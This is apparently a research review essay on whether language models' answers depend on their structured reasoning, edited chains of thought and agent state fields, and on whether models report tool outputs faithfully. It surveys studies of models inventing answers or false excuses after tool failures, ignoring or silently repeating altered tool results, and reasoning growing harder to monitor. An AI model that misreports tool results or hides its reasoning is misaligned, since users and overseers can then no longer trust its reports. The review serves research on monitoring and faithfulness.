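Somov and colleagues report an average gap of about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. That range seems to exclude the largest model, and including it raises the top figure to 24.

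A gap can't be larger than $F_{\text{ID}}$, and most table answers didn't match the model's own query even before the edit, so the small gap for tables doesn't mean that models used the queries well. Llama-3.2 3B had a gap of zero because its answers never matched. Dividing the "both times" column by the "before" column gives a fairer comparison. Of the examples that matched before the edit, about 72% also matched after it in grading, 65% in fact-checking, 49% in program output and 75% in tables.

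Larger models did better at grading, where the rubric defines the grade, and the three largest had gaps of 6 to 13 points. For predicting program output, the gap grew with model size within the Qwen family, from 13 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 42 at 32 billion and 58 at 235 billion. The largest model's answers matched its own trace 74% of the time and the edited trace 17%. The functions are short, so a capable model can probably work out the output from the code without using the trace.

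Most models followed counterfactual edits more often than correcting ones, though fact-checking was closest to an even split. This is surprising because a corrected structure supports the same answer as the original input, while a counterfactual edit makes the two conflict. But the two kinds of edit were applied to different examples. Correcting edits were used only on examples the model had got wrong, which were probably harder, and a correction can change several items at once. The comparison therefore doesn't show that counterfactual edits work better than correcting ones on the same example. It does suggest that models are less reliable when an analyst corrects a mistake, which is the use analysts care about most.

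### Moving the rule into a tool

In a second experiment, the model wrote a tool call instead of the answer. The call's argument was the structure, such as a list of true and false values, and a program applied the rule. Across eight models, most gaps fell below 0.03. The main exceptions were in grading, where Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 0.26 and Falcon-3 3B had one of 0.18. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the grading gap was at most 0.02. The smallest Llama model also failed on program output.

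Somov and colleagues count the tool's output as the model's answer, and the tool applies exactly the rule that the scoring uses. Any call that contains the edited structure therefore produces the answer the scoring expects, so the experiment measures only whether the model copies that structure into the call. The structure appears directly above the call in the model's reply, and the prompt forbids the model to compute the answer itself. Most models with at least 7 billion parameters can copy a short list under those conditions. The experiment doesn't test whether models rely more on the structure when they make a decision themselves.

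The same distinction applies to the ticket action. If an analyst changes the size from 60 to 25 and the model then has to reissue the action, the model might copy the 25 or go back to 60. Software can avoid a return to 60 by sending the edited fields straight to the tool.

Moving the rule into a tool also lowered average accuracy from 49% to 28% on tables, from 40% to 30% on program output and from 59% to 50% on fact-checking. Accuracy in grading barely changed. A model that can bypass a faulty structure sometimes still reaches the right answer, and the tool prevents this. Falcon-3 7B, for example, judged 86% of the table statements correctly with no query, 56% when it wrote a query and then an answer, and 20% when the tool ran its query. Malformed calls may account for some of the drop.

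The size of the improvement in fact-checking is uncertain. In the tool experiment, Qwen-3 8B starts with a gap of 0.63 and Qwen-3 1.7B with a gap of 0.62, but in the paper's main results their gaps are 0.41 and 0.17. The paper doesn't explain the difference. With the tool, both gaps are at most 0.03, so both models improved whichever starting figures are right.

### Difficulty or bypass?

Somov and colleagues give two explanations for the gaps. One is that models find it hard to apply the rule themselves and make mistakes, such as the 6 for a rubric with four true items. The other is that models can apply the rule but bypass the structure and answer from the input. They call the gap largely computational in their conclusion, but attribute the failure to active bypass when they discuss program output.

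The tool experiment can't show whether models have difficulty applying the rule or bypass it. A tool prevents both problems, so the gap would shrink in either case. Other results suggest that both occur, to a degree that depends on the task. Before any edit, small models often contradicted their own rubrics, which suggests they had difficulty applying them. Bypass is more likely in fact-checking, where models reached 82% accuracy without any checklist, and in program output, where the more capable Qwen models followed the edits less.

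The paper reports neither of two simple checks that would help show whether the model bypasses the structure. Researchers could hide the original input after the edit, so that the model can use only the structure. They could also sort the wrong answers by type. If an edit should lower a grade from 7 to 6, an answer that stays at 7 suggests that the model bypassed the structure, while a 4 suggests a counting error.

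Its experiments with stronger instructions provide some indirect evidence. The standard prompt doesn't mention that anyone might edit the structure, so a model that finds a rubric at odds with the student's answer has some reason to trust the student's answer. A more detailed prompt warned of possible edits and told the model to give priority to the structure. The strongest prompt told it to treat the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even against common sense. The values of $F_{\text{Strong}}$ were:

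| Model and task | Standard | Detailed | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, grading | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-3 8B, fact-checking | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, grading | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, fact-checking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-3 32B, fact-checking | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-3 235B, fact-checking | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

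An instruction to trust the checklist doesn't make the rule easier to apply, so the large gains for Qwen-3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B suggest that these models could already apply the rule but had often answered from the evidence instead. In program output, the largest Qwen model's score stayed at about 0.15 even with the strongest prompt.

The result in the last row of the table probably has a different cause. With the strongest prompt, Qwen-3 235B's accuracy on fact-checking fell to zero. Guessing between two verdicts would be right some of the time, so the software probably couldn't find a verdict in most of the model's replies. Somov and colleagues extracted answers by matching text patterns and didn't enforce a schema, so some of the failures they count as unfaithful may be formatting errors.

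### Training models to follow edits

Somov and colleagues also trained two models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. For each edited structure *x*, the preferred response $y_w$ followed the edit and the rejected response $y_l$ kept the original answer. For the first student above, $y_w$ would be a 6 and $y_l$ a 7. Training minimises

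$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_{\text{new}} - d_{\text{old}})\big), \qquad d = \log P(y_w \mid x) - \log P(y_l \mid x)$$

where *d* measures how strongly a model prefers the response that follows the edit, $d_{\text{new}}$ is its value for the model in training, $d_{\text{old}}$ is its value for the model before training, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss falls as the 6 becomes more likely relative to the 7 than it was at the start.

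In grading, this raised Qwen-3 8B's $F_{\text{Strong}}$ from 0.52 to 0.73, more than any prompt did. In fact-checking, $F_{\text{Strong}}$ went from 0.31 to 0.29, even though accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and agreement with the model's own checklist rose from 0.72 to 0.93. The gap between agreement and dependence widened from 0.41 to 0.64. Anyone who judged the trained fact-checking model by how well its verdicts matched its checklists would have wrongly concluded that it had become much more faithful.

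Llama-3.1 8B gained 12 points on program output and no more than 3 points on the other tasks. The program output result varied widely between training runs.

*Breaking the Chain* has no condition in which researchers edit a model's free-text reasoning, so its results can't show whether a checklist influences the answer more or less than a free-form rationale would. The researchers also turned off Qwen 3's built-in reasoning mode, in which the model writes a long chain of thought before answering. With that mode on, a model might count the rubric items more reliably, but it might also reject the edited rubric as wrong.

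### Edits to free-form reasoning

Reasoning models often reject edits to their written reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this on nine open models, using 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had already solved. They cut each chain of thought at one of five points, changed it in one of seven ways, and let the model continue eight times.

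Two of the changes kept the meaning, by paraphrasing the reasoning so far or adding a correct step from another model. Two added noise, either random characters or an unrelated Wikipedia passage. The other three added a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the start of reasoning about a different topic. The main measure was the share of problems for which at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

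Most models recovered almost every time. In one example, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. Such doubts became much more common just after an edit and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. Recovery also lengthened the chain of thought, on average to more than three times its original length when the inserted text was a Wikipedia passage.

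Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage, although it left the content unchanged. The paraphrases removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to about 8% after a paraphrase. Changing the wording could therefore affect the answer more than changing the content.

Recovery also depended more on the model that continued the reasoning than on the model that had started it. QwQ-32B recovered in 97% to 99% of cases, whichever of three models had written the beginning. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered in 65% to 68% of cases.

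von Recum and colleagues count a model that ignores an edit as robust, while Somov and colleagues count it as unfaithful. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the right response depends on who made the edit and why. If a faulty tool inserts a wrong number into the reasoning, the model should reject it. If an analyst inserts a fact that the model couldn't know, the model should use it. A chain of thought has no reliable way to mark the difference. Suppose an analyst changes "more than half" to "about a quarter" in the rationale about the quiet route. A reasoning model might continue with "Wait, last year's sales fell by 60%" and restore its original forecast.

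The study started only from correct reasoning, so it can't show how often a person could correct a wrong chain. Its models could also check the edit before answering, whereas those in *Breaking the Chain* had to answer immediately. We can't tell from the two sets of results whether structured or free-form steps are easier to bypass.

### State fields that control an agent's action

A language model can also depend heavily on a field. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, gave models a record of an agent's current state and asked them to choose one of six actions, such as option A, option B, a veto or a delay. One field in the record determined the correct action. The score combines two results:

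$$B = P(\text{correct new action} \mid \text{decisive state changed}) - P(\text{action changed} \mid \text{irrelevant cue changed})$$

The second term is a control that *Breaking the Chain* lacks. It penalizes a model for reacting to details that shouldn't matter. In the ticket action, for example, the forecast should change with a new size but not with a different spelling of the event's name. Without this control, a model that changed its answer after every edit would seem to follow edits well.

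One experiment, with gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max, varied which parts of the record the models could see:

| What the model saw | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| Full record | 100% |
| Decisive field only | 100% |
| Usual frequency of each action only | 20.8% |
| Surrounding details only | 3.3% |
| Decisive field from a different event | 0.8% and 1.7% |

The models clearly used the decisive field, but the task was very easy. They only had to copy the correct action's code from the field, much as in the tool version of *Breaking the Chain*. The last row shows a danger of depending strongly on the field. When the field came from a different event, gpt-5.4-mini followed it 95.8% of the time and qwen3-max 53.3%. A small program that checked whether the field belonged to the current event reduced both figures to 3.3%.

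Completely removing the decisive information reduced Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.7%. Removing only part of it reduced accuracy by an average of 4.1 percentage points across four models. A test that deletes one field can therefore underestimate how much the model depends on the information in that field, because the same information may appear elsewhere in the input.

Jia also tested whether a format with named fields is enough to connect a model's stated reasons to its actions. Every version of the agent reported its reason, memory, self-state and any veto in the same schema, but in some versions the fields held random content, content from other cases or reasons written after the decision. The version with working state components had a stronger link between fields and actions than all seven comparison versions on all seven datasets, so the shared format alone doesn't create the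 link. The size of the difference is harder to interpret because the score depends partly on how each version produced its fields. Even in the best version, the alignment between reasons and actions was only about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In Jia's test on 300 reports of software faults, the measure also helped predict whether a model would find the file that needed changing. Given one success and one failure, a baseline that included the model's confidence and the consistency of its answers ranked the success higher 87.3% of the time. Adding the state-binding score raised this to 93.5%. Jia tested repairs only in an exploratory check outside the main analysis. Jia uses "causal" only for the effect of edits to the prompt and makes no claim about the model's internal reasoning.

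### Free explanations can predict behaviour

An explanation can be informative even if the answer doesn't depend on it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next one. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered yes-or-no questions about subjects such as a patient's risk of heart disease, and explained their answers in ordinary text. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, in which up to two details had changed. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

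$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 80% to 86%, they add 6 of the 20 percentage points possible, so the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 30%. The NSG ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. It was lowest for moral dilemmas (6%) and highest for diabetes (43%).

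Much of this value didn't depend on a model having special information about itself. Replacing the explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer reduced the gain only slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Self-explanations had a small advantage in all five model families.

Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An observer who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

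Mayne and colleagues measure how well an explanation describes the model's criteria, not the dependence that Somov and colleagues test. They varied the order of answers and explanations at random, so some explanations came after the answer and can't have caused it, but these can still describe the criteria accurately. Conversely, a tool's result can depend completely on a size of 60 even if that number gives little idea of what the model will write for the next holiday. Their method could also compare free explanations with filled-in fields, but they didn't do this.

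Written reasoning may also hold information that readers miss. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained a copy of a reasoning model to predict, from a single chain of thought, how often the original model would repeat its answer and which parts of the question it would need to reach that answer. The trained copy was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text without special training. It was less accurate without the reasoning in its input. The text therefore carries clues about the model's behaviour that its ordinary meaning doesn't convey, and an analyst reading it could make little use of them.

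### Are edits a fair test?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual methods for testing explanations, which change the input and watch the output, suit language models badly. A model can give different answers to the same input, so a change in the output may be due to chance. It can react to a missing comma, so the change may be due to wording. It can answer from what it learned in training even when the relevant words are missing. Artificial inputs can also contain patterns that a model exploits or unnatural text that it refuses to process.

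These objections apply unevenly to *Breaking the Chain*. Somov and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, which removes most of the variation between runs. They also compared each new answer with the one the edited structure implied. A random change would rarely have counted as a success in grading, but it could have in fact-checking, where there are only two verdicts. The objection about knowledge from training supports their conclusion more than it weakens it. If a model answers from memory when its checklist implies a different answer, the answer doesn't depend on the checklist. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation.

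The objection that the inputs are artificial is harder to dismiss, because an edited rubric often contradicts the student's answer, which remains in the prompt. The model may treat the contradiction as an error, even though it would normally rely on its own rubric. The results with stronger instructions suggest that this happened in some models. Testing edits that are plausible given the input, such as a change to a borderline rubric item, would be closer to what a teacher or analyst would do.

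### Choices with no written reasoning

Editing written steps can't directly change reasoning that the model doesn't write down. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves with better base models and with some changes to their architecture.

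A correct action therefore doesn't reveal how the model chose it. The model could have chosen "down" and 60 by comparing last year's holiday sales with ordinary days. It could also have learned in training that business routes are quiet on holidays, or copied the 60 from an earlier action in its context. In all three cases, the JSON is the same, passes the same checks and produces a forecast of 40. A field for the reason doesn't show which of these happened, because the model can cite last year's sales without having used them.

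To find out whether the action depends on the input, researchers would have to edit the input and see whether the action changes. For example, if they raise last year's holiday sales in the prompt from 40 tickets a day to 130, a model that uses those sales should switch from "down" to "up". If it still writes "down", it based its choice on something else. The test has to cover many holidays and routes, since a model may use last year's sales in one case and a general impression in another.

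## Does the model report the tool's output accurately?

Even if the model chose the action for good reasons and the tool computed the right number, the user usually sees only the sentences that the model writes afterwards. Suppose the tool in the ticket example returns 40 tickets a day with a likely range of 30 to 55. The model's reply can misrepresent this result in several ways:

| Error | What the model might write |
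|---|---|
| Changed number | Expect about 45 tickets a day. |
| Wrong unit | Sales will fall by 40%. |
| Wrong sign | Sales will rise by 60%. |
| Unsupported cause | Sales will fall to 40 because of a rail strike. |
| Dropped range | Expect exactly 40 tickets a day. |
| Model's own estimate | Expect about 70 tickets a day, since travel has picked up. |

A program can find the 45 by comparing it with the tool's log. The rail strike and the missing range are harder to catch, because the only number in each of those sentences is correct.

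### SimXAI

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMXAI*, directly measured how accurately a language model reports a tool's output. SimXAI answers questions about a predictive model's decisions. An 8-billion-parameter language model selects one of 11 functions, fills in its arguments and puts the result into words. The paper defines response-to-tool faithfulness as the extent to which the reply preserves the information in the returned output without adding unsupported claims. The test does not check whether the output itself correctly explains the predictive model.

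The test has 71 question-answer pairs about two systems, a text sentiment classifier and a heart rate predictor. The researchers wrote the correct function output for each question by hand and judged each reply faithful or unfaithful. SimXAI's replies were faithful 93.6% of the time for sentiment and 91.5% for heart rates. Splitting 71 yes-or-no judgments between the two systems can't produce both percentages, so they may rest on a different number of judgments. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 85% to 97%. A yes-or-no score also doesn't show whether the unfaithful replies changed a number or invented a cause.

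A second language model agreed with the human judgments about 90% of the time, and Nguyen and colleagues consider it a promising substitute for human judges. But a judge that accepted every reply as faithful would have agreed more than 91% of the time, so this figure doesn't show that the model can detect unfaithful replies.

SimXAI is the only system with a measured faithfulness score. The paper rates three older systems, TalkToModel, InterroLang and XAgent, as "High" because they write their replies with rules or templates. In a study with 30 people, users answered 92.1% of questions correctly with SimXAI and 59.0% with TalkToModel, but much of that difference could come from SimXAI's better handling of follow-up questions. None of the comparisons varies the structure of the tool call or the returned result.

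### A small model that explains its own estimates

Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, used a numerical tool to train a language model and then removed the tool. The tool estimates how much an advanced mathematics course would raise a high-school student's probability of enrolling in a four-year college. A statistical method splits each estimate into a baseline, contributions from the student's characteristics and a residual for whatever those don't explain. For one student, five contributions add up to −0.0340, which gives:

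$$0.2289 - 0.0340 + 0.0201 = 0.2150$$

The baseline of 0.2289 is the average effect, and 0.0201 is the residual. The largest of the five contributions, −0.0463, comes from attending a private school. A large language model turned about 7,300 such breakdowns into prose, and a model with about 2 billion parameters learned to imitate them. Once trained, the small model receives only a student's characteristics and writes the estimate, the breakdown and the explanation itself.

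Pan and colleagues audit the text in four layers:

| Layer | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Text | The baseline, contributions and residual sum to the stated estimate. Each cited characteristic appears with its value and signed contribution. Every number in the prose comes from the breakdown. |
| Attribution | The cited characteristics are the ones that influenced the estimate. |
| Decision | The recommendation matches the numerical model's, or the true best choice in simulations. |
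| Harm | The model doesn't recommend the course to students it would harm. |

For 1,834 new students, 98.8% of the small model's explanations passed the text layer, and the terms summed correctly in 99.7%. The failures were small slips, such as describing a negative contribution as an increase.

The sum rule is a weaker check than it looks, because the residual can absorb any difference. If the small model gave this student an estimate of 0.3000 and a residual of 0.1051, the terms would still sum correctly. The small model's estimates were much less reliable than its arithmetic. They had a correlation of only 0.71 with the numerical model's estimates and understated the differences between students by almost half. The small model recommended the course to all of the students, including 34 whom the numerical model advised against it. In simulations, 99.8% of explanations passed the text layer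 whether the small model had learned from the true effects or from noisy estimates of them.

The large model's explanations passed every time, but only because software repaired or rejected those that failed, so the 100% gives no evidence about the effect of the structure. The small model's 98.8% is more informative because nobody repaired its output, but that model had learned only from explanations that passed. Separating the effect of filtering from that of the structure would require training one copy on unfiltered explanations and another on filtered prose without the breakdown, and Pan and colleagues did neither.

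### Overriding a correct result

A model can ignore what its tool returns. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool. Each tool returned an invented value that contradicted the one a model would probably remember. Seventeen of the models called the tool but left its value out of the answer in 0.7% to 5.5% of cases. The rate was 11.2% for Llama-3.1-70B and 30.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Models invented details less often, and none did so in more than 2.4% of cases. Most models failed much more often by answering without calling the tool.

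In long mathematical reasoning, overriding the tool is a more serious problem. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models that write and run Python while solving a problem. In one example, the code correctly returned 17, but the model followed its own reasoning and answered 18. Overriding correct tool output caused at least 15% of wrong answers across four models and four collections of problems.

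Their remedy uses the model's confidence in its code:

$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $p_i$ is the highest probability the model gave to any token at position *i* of the code. If *C* reaches a threshold, software prompts the model to accept the result, and otherwise to reconsider its reasoning. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models. The check helps when the likely fault is in the code the model wrote. It does not protect against a faulty tool, because the model can assign high probabilities to the tokens of a correct request that the tool then handles wrongly.

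### Repeating a wrong result

Suppose an update makes the ticket tool treat the size of a cut as the share of sales that remains, so that for a 60% cut to 100 it returns 60 instead of 40. A reply of 60 would be faithful to the tool but would mislead the analyst. The model has enough information to detect the fault. If it silently wrote 40, this forecast would be right, but nobody would learn that the tool was broken. The most useful reply would give the tool's result and point out that it conflicts with the size of the cut.

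In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a program that ran their code. Software then altered each number in the output, multiplying or dividing it by a factor between 1.01 and 2 and reversing its sign in half the problems. The models gave the altered number as their answer in 35.5% of runs. On problems they could solve without a tool, they gave the altered number in 33.5% of runs. The rates for individual models ranged from 4.9% to 60.4%. When the factors were between about 2 and 101, the average rate was 24.5%.

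In their reasoning, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the code runs where they went on to give the altered number. In most of these runs, the reasoning also contained the correct value. But across the code and web-search tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated altered content warned the user.

A model may also give a false answer when a tool returns incomplete results. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four models on tasks with files, databases and web requests. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the model reported a total of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Partial results led to a false answer in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied access to the data.

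A model is more likely to reply honestly when the tool returns a clear error message. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on tool results that lacked the information needed to answer the question. When the result had an error status, the model never invented an answer or a false excuse. When the status was "ok" but a redaction marker had replaced the value, it invented one or the other in 45.3% of cases.

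*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared faults at different stages of a tool call in seven models. Disturbing the tool's output caused more failures than disturbing its interface, the user's request or the environment the tool ran in.

### Copying numbers into fixed slots

A program can copy the ticket result into a fixed sentence such as "Expect 40 tickets a day (likely range 30 to 55)". This prevents changed numbers, wrong units and dropped ranges in that sentence, but not in the rest of the reply. If the tool wrongly returns 60, the program will copy that too.

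Slots also don't determine which results the report includes. In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied reports on brain scans and clinical trials. They measured what share of all the different numbers in two reports on the same results appeared in both. If one report gives 100, 40 and 60 and another gives only 40, the overlap is one third. When the language model chose how to fill a template's slots, the overlap was only 61.1%.

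A correctly copied number can still mislead. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, an analysis found 10,041 brain connections that differed between people with obesity and people of normal weight, but only eight after adjusting for body mass index. A template could accurately report the 10,041 and omit the eight. Before the model writes any prose, their method ties both numbers to a single claim, along with the claim's direction and how strongly the report may state it. This raised the overlap by 37.4 percentage points for brain scans and 20.5 for clinical trials. But overlap measures consistency, so a program that always printed the same wrong number would score 100%.

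### Checking numbers against the log

Some systems let the model write its own sentences, then check its claims against the source. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), the model labels each number with its source. Before the text appears on screen, a program compares the number with the source under a stated rule, such as an exact match or rounding to one decimal place. The program marks numbers that match and leaves unlabeled numbers unmarked. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), software makes a signed record of each tool call, extracts facts such as prices and counts, and compares them with the model's claims.

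Solatorio proves that a number can get the mark only if it matches its source, but the proof doesn't cover the sentence around the number. If the tool forecasts a fall from 100 tickets to 40, "Sales will fall by 40 tickets" is wrong even though the number and unit are right. Marks also depend on the model labelling its numbers, and the paper doesn't measure how often models do so.

Kaynar and colleagues measured the effect of a checking system. Their program rejects an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output, and it recalculates sums, averages and counts. The model can then revise its answer once. With these checks, the share of false answers fell from 17.3% to 13.4%. Adding a language model that checked whether the answer addressed the original question reduced the share to 10.8%. Some of the improvement may come from another part of the system, in which a stronger model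 gives advice during the task.

The program's rule is lenient enough that a reply of "40 tickets, down from 130" would pass because the 40 is in the log, even though the original forecast was 100. The program's checks also didn't help with partial results, where 38.3% of answers were false without them and 40.7% with them. Recalculating a total of $32,000 finds no error because it is the correct sum of the rows that the tool returned.

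### Training on faithful reports

Training can influence the whole reply, including the causes it states and wording that slots and number checks miss. It makes a faithful reply more likely but does not guarantee one. Pan and colleagues' small model still failed the text layer for about 22 of 1,834 students, even though it was trained only on examples that had passed.

Training a model to report a tool faithfully could make it repeat the tool's mistakes. Yang and colleagues tried to train three models to resist altered web-search results while still using correct ones. Direct preference optimisation, the most consistent method, reduced the share of altered answers that the models repeated by only 1.1 to 4.7 percentage points, and slightly lowered accuracy when the results were correct. Examples of successful resistance made two of the three models repeat altered answers more often. Simply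 telling models to check conflicting results with further tool calls reduced the share by 5.4 points on average across six models, without lowering accuracy when the results were correct.

For a single forecast, a fixed sentence is the safest choice because it rules out most of the errors in the opening table. Longer reports need number checks as well, and training is most useful for the wording that neither method covers. Detecting a faulty tool requires a separate check, such as recalculating the result from the action's fields.

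### Does a structured call lead to a better report?

None of these studies isolates how a structured action before the tool call affects the accuracy of the model's report afterward, though several vary something close to such an action.

Sethi and colleagues required the model to write a status line, "OK" or "FAILED", before its answer. This reduced the share of dishonest replies from 14.10% to 0.87%. Instructions that told the model to verify the result but didn't require a status line reduced it only to 4.51% or 6.54%. The new instruction also listed the kinds of result that count as a failure, so the status line may not account for the whole reduction. And because every tool result in the test was unusable, a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have had a perfect score.

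Yang and colleagues found that six models repeated altered code output in 40.2% of runs when it came from a tool call, but in only 1.8% when the same output appeared in the user's message. This suggests that models are more likely to accept a number when they have called a tool for it. But the two conditions also differed in whether the models had access to a tool, and neither used a free-text call instead of a structured one.

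*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found that most of the invented tool use in its tests occurred because the software let a model write a call and a final answer in one go, before any tool had run. According to the paper, built-in function calling would probably prevent much of this. Stopping generation after the call would also help, whatever the call's format.

Structured fields make it easier to check a reply against the requested action. If the reply mentions "a fall of 60%", software can compare that with the direction and size in the ticket action, without interpreting a free-form rationale. But the fields could also mislead the model. Suppose the model requests a 60% cut to a forecast of 100, but the tool limits cuts to half and returns 50. The model might still report a 60% fall.

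A direct test would have the model request the same forecasts twice, once by filling in fields and once in free text that a person translates into the same calls. The tool would return identical results both times, and the researchers would count the errors in the model's replies.

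## Does a fixed format make the model reason worse?

Fields make a decision easier to check, edit and reward, but that is of little use if filling them in makes the decision worse. Some studies have found that models lose accuracy when they answer in a fixed format, while others have found no loss or even a gain. Much of the disagreement comes from not separating three changes: asking for the format in the prompt, enforcing it token by token, and making the model fill in fields before it has finished reasoning.

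### Asking, enforcing and answering too early

A model may not follow a format requested in the prompt, but the request can still change how it writes, for example by shortening its reasoning.

Enforcing a format can occasionally make the model write a wrong value. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the model would have answered "89,000" but the format requires 89000. If the software blocks the comma, the model may add another zero and write 890000.

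The order of the fields matters because the model writes from left to right. Suppose a version of the ticket action puts the answer before the reasoning:

```
{
  "size_percent": 60,
  "reason": "Last year's holiday sold 40 tickets a day, against 100 on ordinary days."
}
```

The model has to choose the size, 60, before it writes either sales figure, so the written reason can't influence that choice. If the reason came first, the model would choose the size with the comparison already in its context. An ordinary validator accepts both versions because the order of fields has no meaning in JSON.

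*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a prompting method called STAR lost its benefit when other instructions made the model state its conclusion first. Order should matter less for a model that reasons at length before its visible reply. Order may also have a different effect in diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tests these models with both answer-first and reasoning-first prompts.

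### The losses found in 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, drew attention to the problem. They compared ordinary text, instructions to use a format, the "JSON mode" of commercial services, and a two-step method in which the model answers in text and then converts its answer. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, they also compared a general request for JSON with a request that specified the fields:

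| Model | Ordinary text | JSON requested | JSON with specified fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

These losses came from prompts that requested a format without enforcing it. Formatting failures probably caused some of them. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies on this dataset didn't parse, and its scores improved when a second prompt repaired the syntax. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never produced broken JSON, so its loss needs another explanation.

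On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer field before the reason field in every reply. It scored poorly because it answered without reasoning first, which a different field order might have prevented.

But JSON mode often matched or beat text when the model had to choose from a fixed list, and it clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 possible diagnoses. The direction in the ticket action is also chosen from a list, although choosing it well may take some reasoning.

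### Is the prompt or the enforcement to blame?

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured separately how much asking for a format and enforcing it hurt a model's reasoning. It tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models on problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic. The models answered in ordinary text, JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. For each format except ordinary text, the study ran the same prompts with and without enforcement.

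The open models averaged 61.5% accuracy in ordinary text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Asking for the format therefore lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Every open model lost accuracy on average. Of 144 comparisons, 72 showed a clear loss, four showed a clear gain, and the other 68 showed differences that could be due to chance.

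Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did slightly better on average when asked for a format. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Enforcing JSON did little or no harm to the three newer models, but enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59 points because the model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers.

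Shorter reasoning probably explains part of the loss of accuracy in open models. About 71% of their formatted replies were shorter than the corresponding text replies. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often when the format made a reply much shorter or much longer.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement itself does no harm if everything else stays the same. Their proof compares the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ with and without enforcement:

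$$P_C(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{Z_1 \times Z_2 \times \cdots \times Z_T} \geq P(y^*)$$

Here $P$ is the probability without enforcement, $P_C$ is the probability with it, and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the tokens that the format allows at step $t$ of the correct answer. Each $Z_t$ is at most one, so dividing by them can't lower the probability. For "down" in the earlier ticket example, the formula gives 0.60 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.92.

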